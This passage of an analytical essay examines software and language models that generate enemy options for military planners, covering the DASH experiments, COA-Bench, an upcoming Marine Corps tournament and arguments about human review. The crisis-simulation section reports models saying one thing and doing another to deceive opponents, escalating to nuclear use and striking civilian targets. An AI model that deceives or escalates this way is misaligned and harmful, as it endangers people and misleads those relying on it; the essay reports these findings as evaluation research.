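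A system like this can generate many futures from a few options. If Blue has two options and Red has three at each of four points in a battle, there are six combinations at each point, and the program can produce 6⁴ = 1,296 sequences. All of them use the same three Red options, which in Deep Green's design came mainly from the staff. The simulation might show that two options that look harmless are dangerous in succession, but no branch would include a Red option that was left out at the start.

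### Evolving a surprising vehicle

*Using an Evolutionary Algorithm to Anticipate Military Technological Surprises* (Rowe and Skalnes, 2019) describes a Naval Postgraduate School project that searched directly for surprises, in the form of unfamiliar military vehicles. The project's original topic was whether the methods of Libratus, the poker program, could help with military strategy. Rowe and Skalnes reasoned that most unknown unknowns would be too expensive, too ineffective or too similar to existing technology to matter, so a program might be able to find the few that would matter. In the demonstration, the program built each vehicle from ten properties.

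| Property | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Weight | 10, 50, 250, 1,250 or 6,250 kg |
| Volume | 1, 5, 25 or 125 cubic metres |
| Power | 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 horsepower |
| Turning radius | 1, 2, 4 or 8 metres |
| Number of vehicles | 1, 3 or 10 |
| Material | Wood, steel, plastic or composite |
| Habitat | Land, water surface, underwater, air or space |
| Shape | Car, ship, aircraft, box, sphere or plate |
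| Appearance | New, some use or old |
| Colour | Grey, black, green or red |

Multiplying the number of values in each row gives 1,382,400 possible vehicles. To search such a set, an *evolutionary algorithm* starts with random designs and makes new ones by changing one property of a good design or combining properties from two good designs. It regularly discards the weakest. Here a design scored well if it was rare, cheap, effective in an attack and unlike the designs the program had already considered.

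In one run, the highest-scoring design was a new steel plate in space that weighed 10 kg and had a volume of 125 cubic metres. That much air weighs about 150 kg at sea level, so the plate would have to be an extremely thin hollow shell. Most of the other leading designs were flat plates floating on water. It's hard to see what an enemy would do with many of these designs, though they may be surprising. Rowe and Skalnes present the program only as a way to suggest things planners may have overlooked. If there are too many plates, they say, the user can make plates more expensive and run it again. This is sensible, but a user who keeps removing results that look silly may end up with vehicles that aren't surprising.

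They cite the bombing of the USS Cole in October 2000, when attackers brought a small boat full of explosives alongside the American destroyer. The table can represent a small, used boat, but not the explosives and apparently harmless purpose that made it dangerous. Rowe and Skalnes had included a vehicle's owner and purpose in a longer list of properties, then left them out of the demonstration. The program searches a fixed menu, though a far larger one than RAND's, and can combine the entries in ways its designers never considered.

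### COA-GPT

COA-GPT, an experimental tool from the Army Research Laboratory, uses a language model to write plans. In the version its developers described in 2024, the user gives the model a mission, a description of the terrain, and the positions of friendly and enemy units. The prompt also contains a summary of military doctrine, such as the standard ways to attack an enemy position, and a list of commands the plan may use. The model returns several courses of action, each with a name, a purpose, and orders for every unit. The commander can ask for changes in ordinary language, and the model revises the plan.

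The system then runs the plan in a simulator, which in 2024 was a modified version of the strategy game *StarCraft II*, and reports results such as losses on each side. Planners can use these results to compare or improve courses of action.

In this design the language model writes Blue's plan, and the simulator controls Red's behaviour. Red starts in the positions the user entered, and its units move and fight as the game and its scenario allow. A staff could instead ask a language model to write Red's plan, and the model might suggest a fake surrender. If the simulator couldn't represent a surrender, the program would have to turn the idea into commands such as moving to a point or engaging a unit, and would lose what was new about it.

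COA-GPT was part of the Army's Project Convergence experiment at Fort Irwin, California, from 17 to 29 July 2026. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, its developers designed it to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. Soldiers can now direct the software by drawing on a shared map, which its programme manager, Amar Marathe, describes as a way to make their intentions clear. Researchers can also swap components without rebuilding the whole system, so the 2024 simulator may no longer be part of it. The DVIDS announcement covers Blue's planning but does not explain how the current version generates enemy options.

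### Thunderforge and the Air Force's plans

Scale AI is developing Thunderforge, a planning system for the US military, under a contract announced in March 2025. It is initially for the commands responsible for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. In the company's own account, *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) describe teams of AI agents that use different tools to work on parts of a problem. They write that agents "will be designed to" run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight, test a plan's assumptions and update the plan as the battle changes, so their claims are partly about planned capabilities.

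Tadross and Jonker compare the advantage to a chess game in which one player makes three moves for each of the opponent's. They don't explain where the opponent's moves would come from. A physics-based simulation can calculate whether a missile will reach a ship, but Red's decision to fire it has to come from another source, such as a planner's list, a set of rules or a language model. Thousands of runs that vary the weather and missile accuracy would show how robust Blue's plan is against one Red plan, but they wouldn't produce a different Red plan.

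The Air Force wants AI players on both sides of its wargames. In November 2025 it asked companies for systems in which agents would represent "every entity" in a game and respond to events in real time. The agents would play against each other, against people or alongside them. A year later, Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force department's studies and analysis, said that its tools for exploring Blue's courses of action would work equally well for Red and that it planned to use them for both (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). Niewood also suggested building "personas" of commanders and operators to add some of the confusion of war, which existing games handle badly.

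Personas might resemble RAND's Ivans, with text from a language model in place of hand-written rules. In these public plans, the Air Force hasn't settled on one source for Red's options. An agent for "every entity" could follow a script, choose among a simulator's actions or write its own orders. A simulation could represent every aircraft and commander but omit some of what they could do.

Niewood said that adversaries may think differently and use technology differently, and that the Air Force is working with intelligence agencies to understand how. China will be difficult to understand because it has not fought a major war recently enough for American analysts to study. Because an adversary may think differently, using the same tools for Blue and Red is risky as well as convenient. If one model writes both sides' plans, Red may never try the attack that Blue has overlooked, much as neither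 copy of KataGo learned to capture a ring of stones when it played against itself.

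## What tests of AI-generated enemy options have measured

A staff could test software that writes enemy options by timing it (speed), asking experts what share of the options would work (validity), counting the different kinds of option it produces (breadth), or checking whether it finds attacks the staff had missed (surprise). The most widely reported tests, from the US Air Force, measured speed and validity for friendly (Blue) plans, not enemy (Red) ones.

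Raising a program's score on one measure can lower its score on another. An expert who judges options by doctrine would probably have rejected the motorcycle messengers and swarms of small boats in Millennium Challenge. A program could therefore raise its validity score by leaving out some of the options a staff most needs to see.

### Matching weapons to targets

In 2025 the Air Force ran three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, in which software developers built planning tools and officers tried them. The first, in April, measured speed. Its main result, according to Breaking Defense, was that the AI Transformational Model made battle staff decision-making seven times faster (*AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*).

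The task in DASH 2, that summer, was a narrow one: choosing the best available weapon for an already identified target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software took less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. The software was about as accurate as the people.

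Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that ran the series, gave a more cautious account in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He recalled that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the officers produced three in 16 minutes. That is roughly three times as many plans, far short of the 30 times in the other account, so the two accounts may be based on different counts.

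Claude added that some of the software's plans weren't viable. For example, it might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. An omission like this can spoil many options, because every plan that relies on such a weapon has the same fault. Similarly, according to the Department of War, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. If so, a single flaw caused at least two thirds of that tool's errors.

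This is also a reason not to treat 300 options per problem as a measure of breadth. The options could be different pairings of aircraft and missiles that all assume a clear sky, and an enemy who noticed the assumption could wait for cloud.

### DASH 3 and the 97% figure

In DASH 3, held in September 2025, officers from the United States, Canada and Britain had to produce complete courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike, finding new bases for aircraft and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Six companies and one Air Force team supplied the tools. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the Air Force's own figures.

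| | Time to produce plans | Share judged viable and tactically valid |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 19 minutes | 48% |
| AI tools | Under 1 minute | 97% for the best tool |

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the team behind the experiment, also described the software as "up to 90% faster than traditional methods". Cutting 19 minutes to less than one saves about 95% of the time, so his figure probably comes from a slightly different comparison, but the software is much faster by either measure.

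The viability figures need more care because the table compares the best tool with typical human performance. If seven equally good tools each wrote 20 plans, and each plan had an 80% chance of being viable, luck alone would raise the highest score to about 91% on average. The best tool may well have been much better than the officers, but a commander shouldn't expect 97% from a tool picked at random, or even from the same tool next time.

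Ohlund gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the officers' normal training, gave them one hour, and put them under stress. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants also had to use unclassified approximations of the data they normally work with.

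The people and the tools faced the same unfamiliar problems, and both received about 20 pages of background beforehand. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered some of it, while the best tools retained everything. This would be an advantage in a war too, because staffs will also be tired and hurried.

However, the company behind the 97% tool had first cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The reported planning time of under a minute excludes that work. In a sudden crisis, somebody would have to repeat it, possibly with information that had just arrived.

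The organisers also couldn't fully simulate the weather, so people announced effects such as closed airfields themselves. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out.

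DASH 3 is therefore good evidence that software can quickly turn a well-prepared briefing into plans that experts accept. It's weak evidence about how the software would compare with an experienced staff on familiar problems. It's even weaker evidence about enemy options, because the tools were planning for Blue and neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports any test in which an opponent tried to defeat the plans. An expert can judge a plan viable because the aircraft have enough fuel and the missiles enough range, even when Red has a response that would defeat it.

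*DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a September report on a 2026 experiment in the series, in which a Space Force officer led a mixed crew using several companies' tools. The experiment focused on the officers' workload and on getting the tools to work together, so it doesn't update the 97% figure.

### Sampling more of the enemy's plans

Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, tested how much a plan's apparent quality depends on how hard somebody looks for Red's replies. Their benchmark, COA-Bench, contains 50 invented scenarios, including urban operations, stopping ships at sea and evacuating civilians. A program writes one plan for Blue in each scenario, and that plan stays fixed. Another program then draws one or more random plans for Red, and Red uses the one with the highest quality score:

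quality = 0.5 × effectiveness − 0.3 × cost − 0.2 × risk

Blue's advantage is then

(Blue's quality − Red's quality + 2) / 4

so 0.5 means that the two plans are equally good.

| Red plans drawn | Blue's advantage | Blue's quality minus Red's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .516 | +0.06 |
| 2 | .498 | −0.01 |
| 4 | .490 | −0.04 |
| 8 | .485 | −0.06 |
| 16 | .479 | −0.08 |

Blue's plans look slightly better than Red's with one draw, but the difference disappears with two, and Red is ahead with more. Vidra and colleagues also ran a simple combat calculation that combines each side's strength with the quality of its plan. Blue won 92% of the scenarios (46) against a single Red plan and 82% (41) against the best of eight.

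This result is partly arithmetic, since the best of eight random draws will usually beat a single draw. Blue's results would also have improved if Blue had drawn more plans. But the result does illustrate a mistake a staff could easily make, because Blue's plan will tend to look better than it is if an officer tests it against only one enemy plan from a program. Sixteen draws may not be enough either, because going from eight to sixteen hurt Blue's results about as much as going from four to eight.

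How many draws are enough depends on how often the program writes the plan that matters. Suppose a program suggests a river raid in 5% of its answers. The chance of seeing it at least once in k independent answers is

1 − 0.95^k

The chance of seeing the river raid at least once is 5% with one answer, 34% with eight and 56% with sixteen. A staff would need 59 answers for a 95% chance. If the program never suggests a river raid, the chance is zero however many answers the staff asks for.

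COA-Bench has a more basic limit. Its formula scores each side's plan separately, so Red's best plan is the same whatever Blue does. At the depot, a Red that chose this way might always attack from the north, where a successful raid does the most damage, even if Blue's patrol was waiting there every night. The benchmark can't reward Red for finding a weakness in Blue's particular plan, and finding such weaknesses is the main reason to study enemy replies.

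Vidra and colleagues also had Red choose its plan partly by how well it fitted military doctrine. This changed Red's choice in 56% of the scenarios but left Blue's results nearly the same, with an advantage of .488 and 40 wins. Red may therefore have several quite different plans that are about equally bad for Blue, and a staff that prepared only for the top-scoring plan could easily prepare for the wrong one.

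In another test, five programs with different specialities, such as intelligence and supply, each proposed a plan for Blue. Other programs generated four Red plans against each proposal, and a referee revised the two best proposals to address the strongest criticism. Blue's advantage rose to .509, from .485 for the original plan against eight Red plans. This slightly overstates the gain, because the original plan's advantage was .490 against four Red plans. Blue still won 82% of the scenarios. The revisions reduced the pressure from Red by .002, with a margin of error that included zero, so the plans scored better but were not clearly harder to beat.

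The researchers also reported a bug. They tried to test whether describing a scenario in a way that favoured Blue would change the plans, but measured a change of exactly zero because their software stored the description without using it. After they fixed this, the change was .066. A test of enemy options could fail in the same way, for example if a staff enters a note about Red's new boats and the program that writes Red's plans never reads it.

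The scenarios are synthetic, and the programs draw plans at random instead of reasoning about them. Vidra and colleagues' software includes a version that uses a language model, but they didn't evaluate it in the paper. They present COA-Bench as a small research tool and warn that its scores might reward plans that experts would reject. The results support sampling Red more than once, but they aren't a sound basis for deciding how many samples a real staff needs.

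### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have also asked language models to play the leaders of countries in a crisis. These studies come closer to generating an opponent's behaviour, though they mostly measure escalation or harm. Studies that let a model invent its own moves could reveal more surprises than those that had it choose from a menu.

*Human vs. Machine*, a 2024 paper by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. It measured how often the teams and the models chose particular actions, such as opening fire. They made broadly similar choices but differed on individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. When the researchers had models simulate a team's discussion, the simulated experts agreed with one another far too readily.

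Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices. If that were still true, the Air Force's idea of building personas of enemy commanders would be unlikely to work, because every commander would fight in much the same way. Developers have replaced those models several times, so the result is mainly a reason to run this check on the current ones. The check is easy to run, since it only requires comparing Red's plans under different personas.

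In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then chose an action from a ladder that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models sometimes announced one thing and did another, so they could deceive an opponent. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95% of the games.

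The models could generate their own reasons and bluffs, but their actions came from the ladder. The ladder included options to give way or withdraw, but no model ever selected one, even under severe pressure. A staff that used such a model as Red would never see an enemy back down, and might spend its reserves preparing for a fight that a real enemy would have avoided.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 crisis simulations in which language models acted for nations and selected actions from a catalogue. The study measured harm to civilians. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, while Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. The average harm score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

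In Drinkall's study, how ruthless the simulated nation was depended heavily on which company had trained the model. It would therefore be risky to use the results to predict what a real country would do, which was not Drinkall's aim. An intelligence officer who saw Red strike a power station in one of these games couldn't tell whether the strike reflected Red's situation or the tendencies of the model playing Red. Running the same crisis with several models would at least show how much the result depends on the model.

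*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) cites simulations of this kind as evidence that frontier models can reason strategically about a conflict. That seems fair as a claim about playing the game, but the simulations don't show that the models would think of an attack that wasn't among the actions the game listed, because none of these games gave them a way to carry one out.

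### Many answers that say the same thing

A language model may keep suggesting the same few things even when it is free to suggest anything. Liwei Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), using requests that have no single right answer. For one request, they asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time and collected 50 answers from each. Most of the 1,250 answers fell into two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

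Models tend to give similar answers, both from one run to the next and across companies. The similarity across companies is probably worse for a military staff. An officer who gets the same answer ten times from one program may get suspicious and try another. If the second program gives that answer too, it looks like independent confirmation, although both may have learned it from much the same text.

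Asking a model for enemy plans differs from asking it for metaphors. A request with a map, a list of units and a deadline gives the model much more to work with, and the staff can ask for options that differ from those they already have. A test would have to measure whether this produces a different kind of attack or the same attack at a different hour. Counting options, as DASH 2 did, wouldn't show which of these had happened.

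There is also evidence that models can produce ideas that experts find new. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto recruited more than 100 language-processing researchers to write project ideas and to review ideas without knowing their source. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts' and perhaps slightly less feasible.

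In the same study, the model generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates. This suggests that a model can be both repetitive and original, provided someone generates thousands of answers and discards most of them. In a follow-up study, other researchers carried out a sample of the ideas, and ratings fell more for the model's ideas than for the human ones. Some of the apparent novelty may have come from ideas that sounded good but worked less well in practice.

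A new research idea also differs somewhat from an attack the staff missed, because reviewers can call an idea novel if nobody has published it, even when several experts have already rejected it as useless. Ataraxos's unusual flag positions are a more direct example, but Ataraxos could learn from who won each game, whereas a language model writing enemy options usually has no such feedback.

### Comparing a list with what the enemy did

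None of the tests described so far compared a list of predicted enemy options with what a real opponent then did. Lamparth and colleagues came closest by comparing the models' choices with those of people in the same crisis, but the models' task wasn't to predict what a particular team would do. Someone may have run such a test in secret. Park and colleagues say that security restrictions limit the public evidence on complete planning systems.

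The test would be fairly simple. A program would receive what a staff knew before a battle or wargame and list the enemy's options. The staff would write its own list separately. Afterward, judges would check whether either list included the enemy's actual move.

Suppose there are 50 games, and the staff's list includes Red's move in 35 of them. Two programs' lists also include it in 35 games, but one program lists 8 of the 15 moves that the staff missed, while the other lists only 1.

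| | Red's moves on its list | Moves the staff had missed | Caught by staff and program together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 35 | 8 | 43 |
| Program B | 35 | 1 | 36 |

Both programs score 70%, but Program A is far more useful to this staff. The overall score alone would not show that difference. Usefulness also depends on the staff, since a program that fills gaps for air force officers may not help a navy much.

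The judges would need to require the same number of options in each list, because a program could otherwise do well by writing a thousand. Each option would also need enough detail to change what Blue does, which would rule out vague entries such as "Red attacks from an unexpected direction". Past battles make poor test cases for a language model because its training data probably includes accounts of what happened. For example, a model asked in 2026 to list Japan's options in December 1941 is very unlikely to omit an attack on Pearl Harbor.

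Unpublished wargames avoid that problem, and large ones produce plenty of material. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* (Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk) describes Global 21, a US Naval War College game with more than 700 participants that ran for nine 20-hour days. The organisers tried using AI tools to analyse the game and concluded that such tools can struggle to tell which player decisions mattered. People would therefore probably have to identify Red's important moves before anyone could score an AI-generated list against them.

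A missed prediction wouldn't always mean the list was bad. Red makes only one choice in each game, and it may reject a good option because Blue has visibly prepared for it. If Blue's staff guards the river because the program suggested Red might use boats, and Red then comes by road, a simple scoring rule would count the program's most useful suggestion as a mistake.

### The Marine Corps tournament

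Marine Corps University has organised a tournament in which people play against an AI opponent. It will run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Marine Corps’ New ‘Fight Club’ Pits Humans Against AI* (2026). Players will face the AI in two scenarios, a battle between carrier strike groups and an engagement with drone swarms. Both use Command Professional Edition, a commercial wargame that military organisations use for training and analysis.

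Strategy Robot, founded by Tuomas Sandholm, who co-created the poker program Libratus, built the AI opponent. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*, quotes the Marine Corps as saying that the opponent doesn't follow a script and uses "computational game-theory techniques" to produce and adapt its plans during play. This is the organisers' description, and the tournament should provide some evidence of how accurate it is.

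The conditions suit a search for weaknesses in the program. Players can face it repeatedly if there are enough software licences, and the organisers prefer applicants who already know the game. Pim Niemeijer had twenty games to study Ataraxos, while here a group of experienced players will have four months. If one of them finds a trick that works every time, the public scoreboard may show a sudden jump. If the players share what they learn, others should be able to repeat the trick. The results will depend heavily on whether Strategy Robot updates the program between games.

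The final standings won't show how often the program wins. Each player must complete at least five games in a scenario, and only the five highest scores count, which rewards persistence as well as skill. If a player's scores were spread evenly at random between 0 and 100, five games would average about 50, and the best five of twenty would average about 86. Human players could therefore post excellent scores even if the program beat them in most games. To measure the program's strength, the organisers would have to publish every game.

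The scores also won't measure surprise directly, though the organisers could easily add a test of it. Before each game, players could write down the three attacks they most expect, and afterwards the organisers could check how often the program did something else and won. The tournament includes a language model that answers players' questions about data from their finished games, so the records should exist. The organisers could use the same records to test whether a different program would have predicted the human players' moves.

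Players can find only the surprises that Command's rules allow. A player might discover that drones can use up a carrier's missiles before a later attack, if the software models how many missiles the ship has left. The Marine Corps could therefore learn a good deal about unexamined responses from the results. The final standings will come after play ends in April 2027.

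## Which military decisions can be left to a planner

Nobody has published a test of how often planning software fails to anticipate what a real enemy does. Commanders still have to decide how much to delegate to it, and their staffs miss things too. Letting a program search for enemy options delegates much less than letting it act on what it finds, and most of the dispute is about letting it act.

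### The case for delegating more

An AI planner should be compared with a real staff, which is usually tired and short of time. US Army divisions skip the wargaming step in most large exercises, and staffs usually carry only two enemy options forward. A program that examined two hundred options would still miss some, but that is not a good reason to prefer a process that examines only two.

Waiting is also risky. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memo in which US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delaying the use of anti-drone weapons alongside the risk of using them. Officials who reject a request must sign an explanation. The memo is about approving equipment, but the same reasoning applies to planning, because a staff that spends two days finding the best reply to an attack may find it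 too late to use it.

Sometimes no person is available to decide. Most drones need a continuous link to an operator, according to *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. If the enemy jams the link, the drone crashes or drifts away unless it can carry on alone. Even with a working link, a single drone strike in Ukraine typically takes three to six people, so an army that wants to fly thousands of drones soon runs out of operators.

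Opponents may also delegate decisions to machines. Bondar and Mande write that Russia is already using fully autonomous drones in Ukraine and learning from each engagement, so "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". In its targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, the US military similarly warns that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI may require "completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report.

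These arguments are strongest for fights that last seconds or minutes. A Russian drone that picks its own targets may force Ukraine to automate its defences against drones, but it doesn't force anyone to let a program choose a campaign plan. If Red hands its planning to a program with a weakness like KataGo's, Blue may gain more by finding that weakness than by copying Red, though it might not find it in time.

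### Prediction, judgment and guesswork

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. AI makes prediction easier. Judgment here means deciding what matters and how much. Suppose a program predicts that bombing a bridge has an 80% chance of delaying the enemy by a day and a 10% chance of killing people in nearby houses. Somebody still has to decide whether the delay is worth the risk.

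Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that as AI makes prediction easier, good data and sound judgment become more valuable, so armies that use AI will depend more on people. They expect automation to work best where the data are good and the goal is clear, as in much routine administration. Where the goal is clear but the data are poor, they warn that armies may automate too soon. They also expect opponents to attack the data and to create situations that are harder to judge.

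People can make some judgments in advance and leave a program to apply them, provided they foresee the kind of case that comes up. A commander could forbid any strike with more than a 5% chance of killing civilians, and a program could apply that rule more consistently than a tired officer. But if the enemy starts storing ammunition under a hospital, the commander may want to reconsider the rule, and would have no chance to do so if the program simply applied it.

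Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen (2023), in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, argue more broadly that machine learning relies on *induction*, or generalising from past cases, while command needs *abduction*, or forming a hypothesis that would explain a puzzling situation. Suppose Red's guns have been silent for two nights. In past cases, silence usually meant that Red was short of shells. But an officer who knows that the river is at its lowest this week might guess that Red is moving the guns to a ford. Hunter and Bowen think more data or computing power can't enable machine learning to perform abduction.

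Hunter and Bowen's argument seems too strong as a claim about what programs can produce. An officer can ask a language model for ten explanations of the silence, and the ford may well be among them, whatever kind of logic produced it. Some programs also learn without past cases. Ataraxos learned Stratego without records of human games, but it needed an exact simulator and millions of games, and neither is available for a war. The argument is more convincing as a warning about checking a program's guesses. A program may suggest the ford, but it has no large set of similar wars from which to learn how often such a guess is right.

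### Deference, and opponents who practise

People who work with a usually reliable machine tend to stop checking it, which psychologists call *automation bias*. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which people did a simulated flight task with or without a computer that monitored the instruments. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People who had it missed more of the events it failed to report than people who watched the instruments unaided. Some also followed its wrong advice when the instruments contradicted it.

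Training may reduce this problem. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an algorithm or a person. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. People who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew most. An army that gives every officer a one-hour course might therefore make the problem worse. Both experiments tested whether people accept wrong advice, which is easier to measure than whether they notice an option nobody has mentioned.

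An opponent can also study a planner once it is in use. The Go program KataGo beat nearly everyone for years before Wang and colleagues trained a program to exploit its blind spot. The 2012 edition of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, quoted in Federation of American Scientists' *weapons autonomy*, listed decoys, spoofing, other enemy countermeasures and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure in these weapons.

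An enemy can study human staffs too, and armies even publish their manuals. But two commanders trained from the same manual will differ in temperament and experience, while two copies of a program may share the same flaw. An enemy that finds the flaw in one copy can exploit it on the same night in every copy that has it. Developers can update the program, but that helps only once they know about the flaw. They can also make its choices less predictable, but that protects against only some flaws, and Blue's random switching between roads didn't protect it from boats.

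### What the person in the loop would have to know

Officials often reassure critics that a *human in the loop* will have to approve what the software proposes. This may well stop some bad proposals, but approving a proposal is a different task from identifying an enemy option that the software left out.

Suppose an officer's screen shows a recommendation to guard the north road tonight, with an expected loss of 3.75. The officer can't tell from this that the program left the river out of its calculations. To catch the omission, the officer would need to see which enemy moves the program evaluated and know that the river is navigable. The officer would then have to work out how a raid by boat would affect the plan, and have the authority to change it. Schelling's impossibility theorem applies here too, since an officer who has never thought of boats won't notice that they are missing from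 the list.

Lack of time makes this harder. Retired admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News, in *How the military is using AI in war*, that the US military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day in its 2026 operations against Iran. If ten officers reviewed a thousand targets in twelve-hour shifts, they would have about seven minutes for each. That might be enough to notice that a building is a school, but it's very little time to consider how Iran might respond to its destruction. Iran's response may also depend on the other 999 targets.

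A rough calculation shows when a review is worth the wait. Let e be the chance that the program's order is bad, c the share of bad orders that the reviewer catches, L the loss from a bad order, and d the cost of the delay. The review is worthwhile if

e × c × L > d

If one order in fifty is bad, the reviewer catches half of those, and each bad order does 100 units of harm, then review prevents an average of 1 unit of harm per order. That justifies a delay that does 0.2 units of harm, but not one that does 3. However, the reviewer may catch almost none of the bad orders that result from an option missing from the model, because the reviewer sees only what the program examined. An opponent can also increase the share of bad orders by seeking out situations where the program fails.

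People can supply missing options more easily before a fight than during one. A group with a week and a map, who haven't seen the program's recommendation, could list ways to attack the depot, compare their list with the program's, and add the river, which the program left out. This is slower than approving orders on a screen, but the staff can do most of it before anyone is waiting for an answer.

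### Comparing decisions

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that objections to one type of military AI don't always apply to another, so people should debate particular systems instead of "AI" in general. The decisions these systems support differ just as much. The table compares four such decisions by how completely a planner can list the enemy's options, whether Blue can undo the act, how much Blue could lose, and how soon it would discover a mistake.

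| Decision | Enemy's options | Can Blue undo it? | Worst loss | When an error shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepting missiles | Mostly limited by physics, apart from decoys and deception | Not once the interceptor hits | A passenger aircraft, or an undefended city | Seconds or minutes |
| Routing supplies | Fairly limited for a single trip | Usually, by changing the next trip | One convoy, if stocks are spread out | Hours or days |
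| Planning a campaign | Open | Less and less as forces move | An army or a war | Weeks or months |
| Using nuclear weapons | Open, including tricks that create a false alarm | No | Millions of lives or more | Probably too late |

**Intercepting missiles** is the best case for letting a machine act quickly. A ship's radar might detect a low-flying cruise missile 30 kilometres away, which at 300 metres a second leaves 100 seconds before it arrives. The analyst Aaron McLean told CBS News that when hundreds of drones and missiles arrive over a few hours, as in attacks on Israel, no human team can decide in time which to intercept and with what.

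Both machines and people can misjudge whether an aircraft is a threat. In 2003 a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile, using criteria that the British inquiry found too broad. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

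Commanders can let the system decide individual shots but set its limits themselves. They can decide beforehand which areas it covers, when friendly aircraft will be there, and how many interceptors it must keep in reserve. The reserve matters because an enemy can exploit an automatic response by sending cheap drones to use up the interceptors. A battery with forty interceptors that fires two at every target will run out after twenty drones.

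**Routing supplies** gives a planner more time and usually more chances to correct its mistakes. If a program sends a convoy down a road that Red has mined, the drivers discover the mines that day, and the next convoy can take another road. The program should vary its routes, because Red can predict where to ambush convoys that always take the fastest road. The staff could also limit how much fuel travels on any one road, so that a single surprise attack can't destroy most of it.

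Many small choices can still add up to something hard to undo. If the program moves fuel north every day because the roads are better there, after a month the army may be able to attack only from the north, although nobody chose that. On 1 August 1914 the Kaiser wanted to send the German army east against Russia instead of west against France, but his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him that a deployment of that size couldn't be improvised. A commander who delegates routing therefore has to check the combined effect of the trips as well as each one.

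**Planning a campaign** involves more possible enemy responses than a planner can list. Red can bring in an ally, stop fighting for a month, attack the harbour Blue's supplies sail from, or offer peace terms that divide Blue's coalition. A mistake may take weeks to show, and by then Blue will have lost troops and fired ammunition that it can't replace. A delay of a few hours rarely does as much harm as choosing the wrong campaign, so a staff has less reason to skip its own review.

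A program can still do much of this work. It can check whether a plan provides enough fuel, compare hundreds of timetables, and suggest enemy moves for the staff to add to their own list. The strongest argument for delegation is that staffs examine too few options. This supports using a program for such help much more than it supports letting the program choose the plan, because the program's list may be long and still omit the move that decides the war.

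**Using nuclear weapons** combines the worst entries in the table. A launched missile can't be recalled, and an intercontinental one takes about half an hour to arrive. Supporters of automation argue that an automatic system would deter an enemy that might otherwise try to kill a country's leaders before they can respond. The Soviet Union built one called Perimeter, which was meant to pass on a launch order if a first strike destroyed the leadership, although people in a bunker reportedly still had to act. Submarines that can survive a first strike provide much the same deterrent without requiring a fast decision, as long as someone with the authority to use them also survives.

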